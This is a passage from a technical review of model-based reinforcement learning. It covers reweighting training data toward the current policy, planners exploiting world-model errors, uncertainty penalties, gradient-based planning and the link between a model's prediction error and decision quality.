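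No algorithm can avoid $c^{\pi'}$, since it can't be expected to match a policy that visits regions the data don't cover. The problem is $c^{\hat\pi}$, because the regions $\hat\pi$ visits are unknown until the model has been fit. It also tends to be large, because if the model underestimates the cost of a rarely sampled region, planning steers the policy there (see the next section). If the data come from running one base policy, $c^{\hat\pi}$ can be infinite.

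Sampling uniformly keeps the mismatch factor finite but not small. On the cartpole grid of 16,807 cells, a policy that spends a tenth of its time in one cell has a mismatch factor of at least 1,681. Ross and Bagnell show that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the single-batch method does as badly as the bound allows.

Their remedy, an extension of an imitation-learning algorithm called DAgger, works as follows.

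1. Compute a policy that does well in the current model.
2. Collect new transitions, half of them from ν and half by running that policy in the real system.
3. Add them to all the data so far, refit the model, and repeat.

The even split is what removes $c^{\hat\pi}$. The loss relative to π′ depends on two errors: the model's error where the current policy goes and its error where π′ goes. The algorithm samples the current policy's states directly, so this error needs no correction factor. The error where π′ goes is at most $c^{\pi'}$ times the error under ν, which the algorithm also samples. Averaged over the rounds, the bound becomes

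$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi')+\bar\varepsilon_{oc}+c^{\pi'}H\left(\bar\varepsilon_{mdl}+\bar\varepsilon_{rgt}\right)$$

Here π is either the best policy found in any round or a policy picked at random from all the rounds. The modelling error $\bar\varepsilon_{mdl}$ is the error of the best model in the class on the combined data. The regret $\bar\varepsilon_{rgt}$ is how much worse the sequence of fitted models did than that best model. It goes to zero over the rounds if the fitting method is a suitable online learner. Refitting to all past data qualifies for many simple model classes, but the usual proofs need a convex loss, and the loss is not convex for neural networks.

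If one model in the class fits all the collected data well, the algorithm finds a policy about as good as any that ν covers well. If the algorithm fails to find such a policy, no model in the class fits the data well, and the engineer needs a better class. With a single batch, by contrast, the policy can fail even when the fit looks excellent. H is still 9,900 at γ = 0.99 with costs between 0 and 1, so this bound too can guide design but can't predict actual performance.

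Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls, using linear models. In the hovering task, it learned good policies with all three exploration distributions they tried, while the single-batch method did so with only one. This held even when they delayed the controls by one step, which makes the dynamics impossible to predict from the current state alone. Their method eventually beat the expert controller. That controller used the true dynamics linearised around a perfect hover, whereas the learned model was fitted to the states that a helicopter reaches in noisy air. An older method by Abbeel and Ng, which used expert data only in the first round, improved for a while and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to a lack of exploration data in later rounds.

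PETS, MBPO and most other online methods already collect data with the current policy, though they seldom reserve half of the data for exploration. But the guarantee applies to an average over all rounds, so we can infer little from it about round 200, when the policy has just changed and 99.5% of the buffer comes from earlier policies.

### Weighting old policies by similarity

Wang and colleagues ran MBPO on standard simulated robots and regularly computed the model's error both on samples from all policies so far and on 1,000 fresh samples from the current policy. The error was clearly higher on the current policy's samples.

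Part of the reason could be that the network had not finished learning the latest data. The PDML paper tested this by saving the model and buffer at several points and training the model to convergence. The table gives the one-step error on new data for a two-legged walker, averaged over eight runs. The last row is for PDML, the method the paper proposes.

| Real steps so far | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
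|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| MBPO, trained to convergence | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| PDML | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Longer training cut the error by 29% to 44% at the three middle checkpoints, although Wang and colleagues describe its effect as "not obvious". Unfinished training therefore explains a fair part of the gap, but PDML's error was still 27% to 60% below that of the converged model. The comparison is imperfect because the runs train different policies, and some policies visit states that are easier to predict.

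PDML keeps a copy of every past policy and weights its data by how similarly it acts to the current one. For an old policy $\pi_i$, the weight is

$$w_i\propto\frac{1}{\xi_i},\qquad \xi_i=\text{average total-variation distance between }\pi_i\text{ and the current policy}$$

with the average taken over the states in the buffer. Three old policies at distances of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 would get 9%, 18% and 73% of the weight. The formula would give the newest policy infinite weight, as its distance from itself is zero, so PDML sets that weight separately. It is at least 2% of the total and never below that of any older policy. The model then trains by ordinary maximum likelihood on data drawn with these weights.

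The bound by Xu and colleagues shows that similar actions do not guarantee similar states. Wang and colleagues use action distance because they consider the occupancies too hard to estimate from so few samples.

Adding the weights to MBPO raised returns on all three robots in the table below. Wang and colleagues also tried a much simpler scheme in which a policy's weight decays exponentially with age, and the table shows results for the best of the four decay rates they tried.

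| | MBPO | Decay with age | PDML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,126 | 3,383 | 3,641 |
| Walker (two legs) | 4,366 | 4,643 | 5,304 |
| Humanoid | 4,148 | 5,198 | 5,885 |

Weighting data by age alone achieves about 30% of PDML's gain on the walker, half on the hopper and 60% on the humanoid. Much of the benefit therefore comes from favouring recent data, although similarity adds something in every case. PDML also gains from using the same weights to choose the states where simulated rollouts start. Wang and colleagues tested each use separately and found that applying the weights to model training helped more than applying them to the choice of start states, but combining them worked best.

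### Weighting single transitions

A policy-level weight treats all the data from one policy alike, including the stretches in which an old policy happened to behave like the new one. Ma, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Policy-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Transition Occupancy Matching*, weight each transition separately. Their method, TOM, extends occupancy to triples: $d(s,a,s')$ is how often a policy makes the transition from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$. Write $d$ for the current policy's transitions in the real environment and $\hat d$ for its transitions in the model. If rewards are positive, then up to a constant

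$$\log J^*(\pi)\ge\mathbb{E}_{\hat d}\left[\log r(s,a)\right]-D(\hat d\,\|\,d)$$

where D is the KL divergence or any divergence at least as large. The reward part is a job for the policy. The model's job is to make the policy leave the same footprint in simulation as it would in reality.

Computing $\hat d$ by simulation would bring back compounding error, so TOM uses the buffer instead. It trains a classifier to distinguish the last 1,000 transitions, which stand in for the current policy, from the buffer as a whole. If the classifier gives a transition a probability of 0.8 of being recent, that transition is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as common under the current policy as in the buffer. TOM then learns a kind of value function that uses the logarithm of this ratio as the reward, so that a transition also counts as relevant if it leads to other relevant transitions. TOM computes the weights from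 the ratio and the value function together, and the model again trains by weighted maximum likelihood.

Ma and colleagues first tried TOM on a toy driving task with a smooth road through rocky ground. A linear model can describe the road but not the rocks, and most of the data came from random driving over the whole map. TOM did far better than unweighted training. But it also received one expert trajectory to represent the current policy, which indicated which part of the map mattered.

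The tests on five simulated robots are more informative. TOM did best overall on four of them, and its return on the humanoid was at least 60% higher than plain MBPO's. These results come from four runs per method, and the curves plot the highest return so far, which hides any later collapse. The improvement must have come from better one-step predictions or from better start states, which TOM also picks using its weights. It cannot have come from less compounding of errors, because all rollouts were a single step long.

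Wei and colleagues report that TOM outperformed PDML, but they compared it with an earlier workshop version of PDML, in which a transition's weight decays exponentially with its age. Wang and colleagues found such a scheme weaker than the published method, so it remains open whether TOM or the published PDML is better. Ma and colleagues show that age is an imperfect guide to relevance, since TOM quite often gave older transitions higher weights than newer ones during training.

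### Fixed datasets

An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset, so it can't follow Ross and Bagnell's advice and collect more. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning*, weight each transition by the ratio of the two occupancies,

$$\omega(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_b}(s,a)}$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. If a state-action pair makes up 2% of the current policy's occupancy and 0.5% of the data, it counts four times. With exact ratios, the weighted average over the dataset equals the average over the current policy's occupancy, which is the one that the simulation lemma requires. Their method, AMPL, alternates between retraining the model with these weights and improving the policy, with a penalty for behaviour that looks unlike the data. The penalty comes from the same bound, which still contains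 a policy term but averages it over states where Xu and colleagues take the worst one.

On 16 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning, AMPL averaged 83.8, and the best of eight other methods averaged 61.7. AMPL's lead comes from the maze and simulated robot hand datasets. On the nine locomotion datasets, it averaged 76, below the 83 of a model-free method called FisherBRC. When Yang and colleagues trained the model only once and without weights, scores fell in all three groups. They fell most in the mazes, where a good policy has to combine pieces of different recorded routes, so its occupancy differs a lot from that of the data. This test removed the weights and the periodic retraining together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

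D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search*, go further and ask which of the states that the policy visits matter for improving it. Their algorithm, GAMPS, improves a policy with adjustable parameters φ by following the gradient of the return. It takes the states and actions from real data and uses the model only to estimate how valuable each action is. The weight of the transition at step $t$ of a trajectory is

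$$\omega_t=\gamma^t\;\prod_{m=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_m\mid s_m)}{\pi_b(a_m\mid s_m)}\;\sum_{l=0}^{t}\left\|\nabla_\phi\log\pi(a_l\mid s_l)\right\|$$

The discount gives later transitions less weight. The product is the probability of the actions so far under the current policy, divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. The sum measures how strongly the probabilities of those actions respond to a change in the policy's parameters. It covers past actions because they led to the transition. If the policy could take only one action at each step so far, whatever its parameters, the sum is zero and the transition gets no weight.

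D'Oro and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid where movement has opposite effects in the upper and lower halves, and the agent cannot return once it enters the lower half. The policy is already fixed in the lower half, so it only needs to learn what to do in the upper half. They gave the model only the action as input, not the state, so it could describe either half correctly but not both. Unweighted training mixed the dynamics of the two halves, while GAMPS gave more weight to transitions that could still improve the policy. GAMPS outperformed the unweighted model for every amount of data they tried. It also did better on a minigolf game and a simulated swimmer, with datasets of 50 and 100 trajectories. The grid is close to a best case for reweighting, since the model class is badly misspecified and the part that matters is simple.

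### What the weights cost

Uneven weights leave the model with less data to learn from. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would give an average of the same precision. Take the buffer of 50,000 transitions, of which 250 come from the newest policy, and let all the older ones share the remaining weight equally. Wang and colleagues tried several shares for the newest policy, and their results follow the effective sample size quite closely:

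| Share of the newest policy | Effective sample size | Result for PDML |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 47,800 | good (the default) |
| 10% | 17,800 | good |
| 30% | 2,700 | worse |
| 50% | 1,000 | worse |
| 70% | 500 | worse |

Taken alone, the bound that motivates PDML implies that the newest policy should get all the weight. But the bound leaves out the error from fitting a network to 250 transitions, and in practice that error soon outweighs the benefit of matching the current policy more closely. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the newest policy no more than 10% of the weight. They also warn that a model tuned so closely to the current policy may generalise poorly on tasks that require exploration.

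This problem is worse for GAMPS because its weights contain a product over time. In the earlier example, where the new policy pushes left 57% of the time and the old one 50%, each step multiplies the weight by 1.14 or 0.86. After 100 steps, 1,000 recorded trajectories have an effective sample size of about 140. After 500 steps, a few trajectories carry almost all the weight. D'Oro and colleagues accept that performance will degrade as the policy moves away from the data, and suggest stopping when the effective sample size gets too small.

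AMPL's ratio of occupancies avoids the product, but the ratio has to be learned. Yang and colleagues learn it using a rule that the occupancy of a state-action pair must equal the contribution from the start states plus the contribution from earlier pairs, discounted by γ. They adjust a network until the two sides are equal. Their proof that the underlying iteration converges covers only finite problems in which the current policy stays close to the behaviour policy, which is when the ratio is least needed.

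Three established estimators did worse when Yang and colleagues put them into the same algorithm. On one dataset for the two-legged walker, one estimator produced values that were nearly all zero at first and nearly all one later, so the weights ended up having no effect on the fit. Another's estimates drifted towards very small and very large values, so a few transitions dominated the fit.

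## Why do planners and policies end up exploiting the model's mistakes?

Even if reweighting worked perfectly and the model's errors averaged zero on the current policy's states, a planner would still tend to choose plans whose returns the model overestimates. The planner searches for the highest predicted return, and a prediction can be high because the plan is good or because the model's errors raise it. When a planner or policy takes advantage of such errors, researchers call this model exploitation.

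### The optimiser's curse

Suppose L plans are equally good in reality, and the model's prediction for each is off by an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. No single prediction is biased. But the planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, which here is the plan with the largest error in its favour. On average, that error is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln L}$$

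| Plans compared | Bound | Exact expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1σ | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 3.0σ | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.7σ | 3.2σ |
| 10,000 | 4.3σ | 3.9σ |

This is the optimiser's curse. It does no harm when all the plans are equally good, but when one is better, it can lead the planner to choose a worse one. Suppose one plan has a real return of 100, the others have 98, and σ = 1. The planner picks the best plan 92% of the time when there is one alternative, but only about a third of the time when there are 99, because at least one of them usually has an error large enough to rank it first.

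Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, saw signs of this in models that predict from camera images. From each state, they ran 128 of a planner's candidate plans in the simulator. As the planner chose among more candidates, choices based on outcomes in the simulator kept improving, while choices based on the model's predictions levelled off. The formula overstates the problem somewhat, because similar plans pass through similar states and share much of their error, and an error common to all plans doesn't change their ranking. Averaging several models also reduces the part of σ that the models don't share.

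Policy shift can occur without this selection. A policy copied from a human expert may also visit states that the data barely cover. The model's errors will be larger there, but they could as easily be pessimistic as optimistic. Choosing plans or policies for their high predicted return favors those whose returns the model overestimates, so the errors that remain after selection are optimistic, even on familiar states where the model's errors are balanced overall.

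The two effects reinforce each other. Suppose there are 100 equally good plans, of which 90 stay in familiar states, where σ = 0.1, and 10 leave them, where σ = 1. The planner picks one of the 10 unfamiliar plans more than 99% of the time and overrates it by about 1.5 on average. This is why the mismatch factor for the planner's own policy tends to be so large in Ross and Bagnell's bound.

### Can a more accurate model prevent exploitation?

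*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. For problems with finitely many states and actions, it proves that such a pair exists whenever the policy's action probabilities can vary continuously, unless the ordering of all policies is exactly the same in the model and the real environment, or all policies score the same in one of the two. Restricting the search to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not rule out such pairs.

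The proof looks at small changes to a policy. If some change raises the return in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change are a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order. If no policy has such a change, the two returns always rise and fall together, and the paper shows that the model and reality must then rank all policies identically.

The theorem says nothing about how large the reversal is or whether a planner would ever find it. A reversal worth a millionth of the return would count. So the paper also asks when the model and reality can disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each. With rewards between 0 and 1, and a model that misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at any state, this is impossible as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is no longer than

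$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With δ = 0.005 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is about 15 steps. At γ = 0.99, where the effective horizon is 100 steps, the same model could in the worst case reverse the ranking of two policies whose returns differ by up to 33 out of 100. Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma, from which the paper derives its result, gives the same figure. Improving the model's accuracy limits the damage only slowly, because the safe horizon grows roughly with the square root of 1/δ.

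### Values of states that cannot occur

An agent that trains on simulated data can also exploit errors in its value function. To update the value of a state, it adds the next reward to its current estimate of the next state's value. If the model predicts a next state that cannot occur in the real environment, that estimate is arbitrary, because the agent can never visit the state to check it.

*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) tests this in a grid world where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the centre. A border of cells that the agent can never enter surrounds the grid. The model is perfect except that it lets the agent step into the border. All values start at 1, which makes the border look attractive.

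An experiment compared five versions of Dyna over 250,000 steps. Three of them updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states, and all three soon stopped improving. High values spread from the border into the neighbouring real cells, so the agent kept heading for the border instead of the goal. The two versions that worked used a backward model, which takes a real state and generates a state that could have come before it. The agent then updates the simulated state's value towards the real one's. The simulated state may still end up with a wrong value, but the agent never updates a real state's value towards it.

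The results fit the hypothesis less well on standard tasks with learned models. In the simple games Catcher and Puddleworld, the three vulnerable versions did worse than an agent with no model, as the hypothesis predicts. In cartpole, however, two of them did better than that agent. One of the two protected versions also did worse than the agent with no model in Puddleworld, probably because it passed information about rewards back only one step at a time. Invented values explain some of these failures, but the speed at which information about rewards spreads clearly matters too.

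### Rollouts that stop too soon

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found a similar failure that occurs even with a perfect model. They replaced the learned model with the true dynamics in the standard offline method, where the agent starts rollouts of a few steps from recorded states. Scores collapsed on most datasets, although the change should have raised them. The table shows results on three of the nine datasets for MOBILE, a leading method at the time, and RAVL, their proposed remedy.

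| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The agent uses the value of each rollout's last state to update the value of the state before it, but it never tries an action from the last state, so that state's own value isn't updated. This is usually harmless because other rollouts pass through the same state earlier. But some states can be reached only on the final step. Their values stay arbitrary, and the policy learns to steer toward whichever of these states has the most overestimated value.

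Sims and colleagues reproduced this with a point moving on a plane. With 10-step rollouts, the final policy moved the point to an arbitrary spot at the edge of its reach, regardless of the reward. Supplying the correct values for only the edge states, which were 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem completely. On the walker, the value estimates exploded although the simulated rewards stayed below 10. The model's reward errors would have had to be around 10⁸ to explain these estimates.

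Swapping in the true dynamics removes both the model's errors and MOBILE's penalty for model uncertainty. The collapse therefore suggests that the penalty had mainly been keeping the agent away from edge states, which also tend to lie far from the data. RAVL handles edge states directly by training several value functions and using the lowest estimate. Sims and colleagues caution that learned models are already very accurate on these benchmarks, and that model errors may matter more elsewhere.

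### Short rollouts from real states

Short rollouts cause this problem, but they also give the policy less opportunity to exploit the model. Janner and colleagues bound the error in the return from MBPO's k-step rollouts by $2R_{\max}$ times

$$\frac{\gamma^k\,\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the largest total-variation distance between the current policy and the one that collected the data, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's one-step error, also in total variation, on the current policy's states. A longer rollout follows the current policy for longer, which shrinks the first term, but it also relies on the model for longer, which raises the second. Subtracting the bound at k from the bound at k + 1 shows that another step pays off as long as

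$$\gamma^k\,\varepsilon_\pi>\varepsilon_m$$

When γ = 0.99 and the policy distance is twice the model error, the best rollout length is 69 steps. If the model error is larger than the policy distance, it is best not to use the model.

In the first version of Janner and colleagues' bound, the best number of model steps was always zero. They knew the model's error only on the old policy's data, so they assumed the worst case, in which the error on the new policy's states is higher by $2\varepsilon_\pi$. When they measured the error under new policies, they found that it increased with the distance between the policies, but more slowly when the model was trained on more data. The worst case was too pessimistic, and this justified using the model for at least a few steps.

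They set the actual rollout length by experiment. On the one-legged hopper:

| Rollout length | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 step throughout | keeps much of the benefit |
| 1 step at first, rising to 15 | best |
| 200 steps | model still accurate enough, but the policy learns less well |
| 500 steps | too inaccurate for effective learning |

On a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance that SAC, the model-free method it builds on, reached after 3 million. This is partly because MBPO updates the policy 20 to 40 times per real step. But SAC learned only slightly faster than usual when updated equally often, so the simulated data also help. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), once the model is good enough, the training data often contain 5 to 20 times as many simulated transitions as real ones, and the real ones limit the effect of the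 model's bias.

Janner and colleagues also tested directly for exploitation. For a trained hopper policy, returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas the optimiser's curse would produce overestimates. Short rollouts may not be the only reason, because MBPO also draws each simulated step from a randomly chosen member of an ensemble, so a policy cannot exploit one network's mistake for long.

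### Learning how far to trust the model

A fixed rollout length treats all states alike, although a model may be reliable in open space and poor near contact with an object. Xiao and colleagues learn a separate horizon for each state. Their method, AdaMVE, treats the model's one-step error as if it were a reward and learns its expected sum over the next h steps, $\hat E(s,h)$, in the same way that an agent learns a value function. It then estimates the value of a state by averaging over rollouts of every length up to a maximum, with weights

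$$w(h\mid s)\propto e^{-\hat E(s,h)/\tau}$$

where τ sets how sharply errors count. With τ = 0.1 and expected errors of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for rollouts of zero, one and two steps, the weights are about 71%, 26% and 4%.

Xiao and colleagues tested rollout horizons in a maze of four rooms, using a model that was perfect in three of them and completely wrong in the fourth. Learning diverged when they used the same horizon everywhere. Their method, AdaMVE, shortened the horizon in the fourth room and beat both the fixed-horizon method and a model-free agent. Its rule is rather cautious, though, because even with a perfect model it gives all rollout lengths equal weight, which makes the average horizon only half the maximum. It also learns the model's errors from recorded transitions, which provide little information about places the agent has not been.

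*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) applies a similar idea to MBPO by varying the rollout length with the model's uncertainty in each region.

### Uncertainty penalties and pessimistic models

Most offline methods protect against exploitation by making unfamiliar plans look worse. MOPO, a method from 2020, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

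The uncertainty $u$ usually measures disagreement within an ensemble of models. In the example with 10 unfamiliar plans out of 100, suppose $u$ equals σ and λ is 2. The planner then chooses an unfamiliar plan less than a fifth of the time, instead of nearly always. The penalty works only if the disagreement reflects the actual size of the errors, but networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

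Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoid estimating uncertainty. They set up a game in which the policy tries to raise its return and the model tries to lower it:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\hat T}\ V^\pi_{\hat T}\quad\text{such that}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\mathrm{TV}(\hat T_0,\hat T)^2\right]\le\xi$$

Here $\hat T_0$ is the model from ordinary likelihood training and TV is the total-variation distance. The constraint keeps the model close to $\hat T_0$ on the recorded transitions but not elsewhere, so the model can become arbitrarily pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. In practice, RAMBO alternates between updating the policy and the model. A model update makes an outcome less likely if its reward plus the value of its next state is higher than the agent's estimate, and more likely if it is lower. If the set of allowed models contains the true one, the worst-case return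 is a lower bound on the real return.

The averages below cover the 12 locomotion datasets for which Sims and colleagues list scores.

| Method | Protection against exploitation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | penalty for model uncertainty | 70.3 |
| MOBILE | a later penalty of the same kind | 80.0 |
| COMBO | lower values for unfamiliar actions | 66.8 |
| RAMBO | pessimistic model | 67.7 |
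| RAVL | lowest of several value estimates | 77.3 |
| EDAC | lowest of several value estimates, no dynamics model | 76.0 |

RAMBO has the stronger theory, but its average is slightly below MOPO's, and it scores only 56.7 on the walker's medium-expert data, where MOPO gets 112.9. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats the RAMBO paper's argument that COMBO's policies get stuck in local optima more easily, but COMBO and RAMBO have almost the same average. EDAC uses no model and still does better than three of the five model-based methods, so pessimistic value estimates seem to account for much of the benefit on these tasks.

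### When uncertainty is a poor guide to danger

Engineers sometimes use the same penalty for safety, on the assumption that a plan the model is unsure about is a risky one. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested this on a simulated robot that crosses a 10-metre arena with 8 fixed and 4 moving obstacles. The robot senses its surroundings with a laser scanner and cannot see everything. Wang kept the model and the planner the same and changed only the penalty:

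| Penalty based on | Collisions at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in the ensemble | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| A classifier trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Smallest predicted distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Penalising uncertainty made the robot crash more often. The ensemble's disagreement correlated only weakly with closeness to a collision (about 0.11). The models' predictions differed where the scanner readings were ambiguous or data were scarce, but were similar in some narrow passages where the robot was likely to hit something. The penalty therefore pushed the robot towards predictable places, some of which were dangerous.

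This is consistent with the offline results. The penalty in MOPO protects against relying on predictions that may be wrong, while a safety penalty has to identify bad outcomes, including ones the model predicts correctly. Wang limits the finding to partially observed settings with abrupt costs such as collisions, and says that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly when the agent sees the full state and the dynamics are smooth. The ensemble also had only three members.

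### Planning by gradient descent

Because a neural network is differentiable, a planner can also improve a plan by gradient descent. It rolls out one sequence of actions, computes how the predicted distance to the goal would change with each action, adjusts all the actions slightly, and repeats. This requires far fewer rollouts than the cross-entropy method, but it is very good at finding the model's mistakes, because the gradient points towards whatever lowers the predicted distance, even if the actual distance would not fall. Researchers use the same procedure to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network fail.

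Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured this exploitation on PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a target in a maze. As gradient descent optimized the plan, the predicted distance to the goal fell, but the actual distance in the simulator did not. When they planned with the cross-entropy method instead, the two distances were almost equal.

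Their base model, DINO-WM, turns each camera image into a vector $z$ with a fixed, pretrained network and learns to predict the next vector from $z$ and the action. They tried two ways of fine-tuning it. *Online world modeling* resembles Ross and Bagnell's procedure: run the gradient planner, carry out its plans in the simulator, and train on what really happened. *Adversarial world modeling* needs no simulator and synthesises its data from the existing recordings:

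1. Take a recorded transition: $z$, the action $a$ and the next vector $z'$.
2. Add small random changes to $z$ and $a$, within fixed limits.
3. Compute the direction in which further changes would increase the prediction error most quickly, take one large step that way, and cut the changes back to the limits.
4. Train the model to predict the original $z'$ from the altered $z$ and $a$.

Training on the altered data approximately solves

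$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\ \max_{\|\delta_z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_z,\ \|\delta_a\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_a}\left\|f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\,a+\delta_a)-z'\right\|^2$$

The altered examples are slightly false, since a different action would lead to a slightly different next state. But they stop the model's predictions from changing sharply with small changes in its input, much like the weight caps that Asadi and colleagues tested. This leaves fewer spurious minima where gradient descent can get stuck. It also suggests why large alterations hurt: in one task, performance could drop a lot when Agrawal and colleagues set the limits on changes to $z$ too high.

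They tested the planners on six simulated tasks: PointMaze, pushing a T-shaped block into position (PushT), going through a door to another room (Wall), reaching a point with a two-joint arm (Reacher), and using a robot arm to arrange a rope or a pile of small particles. Scores for the rope and particle tasks measure similarity to the target shape, up to 100. Scores for the other four tasks are success rates in per cent.

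| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online | Gradient, adversarial | Cross-entropy, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Rope | 18 | – | 39 | 39 |
| Particles | 74 | – | 79 | 80 |

Adversarial training clearly improves gradient planning, which then matches or beats the cross-entropy method on every task but the last, where it is one point behind. The leads over the cross-entropy method are less certain because each score comes from 50 trials, so 98% against 92% on PointMaze is a difference of three trials.

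The speed advantage is larger. The cross-entropy method ran 9,000 rollouts per plan (30 rounds of 300), while the gradient planner ran 100, one per step. The difference in time is less than 90-fold because a graphics processor can run many rollouts in parallel, but Agrawal and colleagues still report that gradient planning took at most a tenth of the time. On PushT, gradient planning took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes per plan, while the cross-entropy method took between a few minutes and over half an hour.

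Online training gave the model correct data from the states the planner visits, but it helped only on PointMaze and did not narrow the gap between predicted and real distance. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better coverage alone will not make gradient planning work, and that the model's predictions must also change smoothly as the actions change. That is plausible, but they fine-tuned for only one pass over the new data, so alternating between planning and retraining for longer might work better.

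The seventh task used real recordings of people wearing head-mounted cameras. The planner had to find a sequence of movements, each described by 48 numbers, that would bring the body into a target pose. At longer horizons, gradient planning came closer to the target with the adversarially trained model than with the original model. At the longest horizon, the cross-entropy method with the original model did worse than both. But it had only 1,280 rollouts per plan, about a seventh as many as on the simulated tasks, and had to search a much larger space.

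## Does a model with lower prediction error give better decisions?

Models with lower prediction error tend to give better decisions, but the more accurate of two models can still give much worse ones. How closely prediction error tracks decision quality depends on the task, the planning horizon and the states on which researchers measure the error.

### Likelihood and reward in 3,400 models

The original evidence comes from Lambert and colleagues, who collected 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models trained with PETS. They averaged each model's reward over ten trials and computed its likelihood on three kinds of data: expert trajectories, data from a run that had solved the task, and points spread over the whole state space.

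Higher likelihood did not always mean higher reward. On expert data, reward tended to rise with likelihood, but with a lot of scatter. The trend weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on the datasets with the widest coverage.

The distribution gap explains part of this, because a planner that keeps the pole upright never visits most of the cartpole grid. Some of the scatter is probably noise, because ten trials give only a rough estimate of a model's average reward.

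In a second experiment, Lambert and colleagues trained 50 cartpole models of each of four types on the grid of 16,807 points and ran the planner after every pass over the data. With networks that predict a probability distribution, reward peaked and then declined, while the loss on held-out data was still slowly improving after 500 passes. Choosing the model with the lowest held-out loss would therefore have given lower reward than stopping at the peak. But the loss on the agent's own data began to rise before the reward fell, so it could serve as a warning.

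In an ordinary PETS run on cartpole, reward also reaches its maximum of about 180 well before the loss reaches its minimum. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch, because reward already at its maximum cannot rise further as the loss falls.

Lambert and colleagues deliberately searched for a model that predicted well but led to poor decisions. They started from a trained cartpole model with a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters. They used CMA-ES, a search method that tries random variations and moves towards the best ones, to lower the reward while heavily penalising any drop in likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood improved slightly. The two models' plans looked much the same except for one peak in the action at step 25.

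So a model can assign high likelihood to data from the task itself and still lead to low reward. The experiment shows that such models exist, but it found them through a deliberate search and does not estimate how often ordinary training produces them.

Lambert and colleagues also tried to reduce the mismatch by reweighting the training data. They drew 25 million transitions at random from cartpole's state space, measured each one's distance $d$ from an expert trajectory, and weighted its loss in proportion to $e^{-d}$. With training sets of 10 to 2,500 points, the weights improved reward when the set was small but made it more variable when the set was large. Using only points very close to the expert trajectory hurt performance, because the planner's random search strays into states where the model has no relevant data. The method also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, which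 makes it impractical for a new task. A simpler change, computing the validation likelihood on whole trajectories instead of shuffled transitions, slightly strengthened the likelihood's correlation with reward.

These results come from two simulated tasks and one planning method, and the training-time and search experiments used only cartpole. Lambert and colleagues call the work an initial exploration.

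### Errors that leave the ranking unchanged

A planner can choose well without exact predictions of where each plan leads, as long as it ranks the plans correctly. Suppose three plans would move a cart to positions 1, 2 and 3, and the goal is position 0, so the first plan is best. The planner picks the plan whose predicted outcome is nearest the goal. The table compares three models that are wrong in different ways.

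| | Predicted outcomes | Mean squared error | Shared part | Plan-specific part | Planner's choice |
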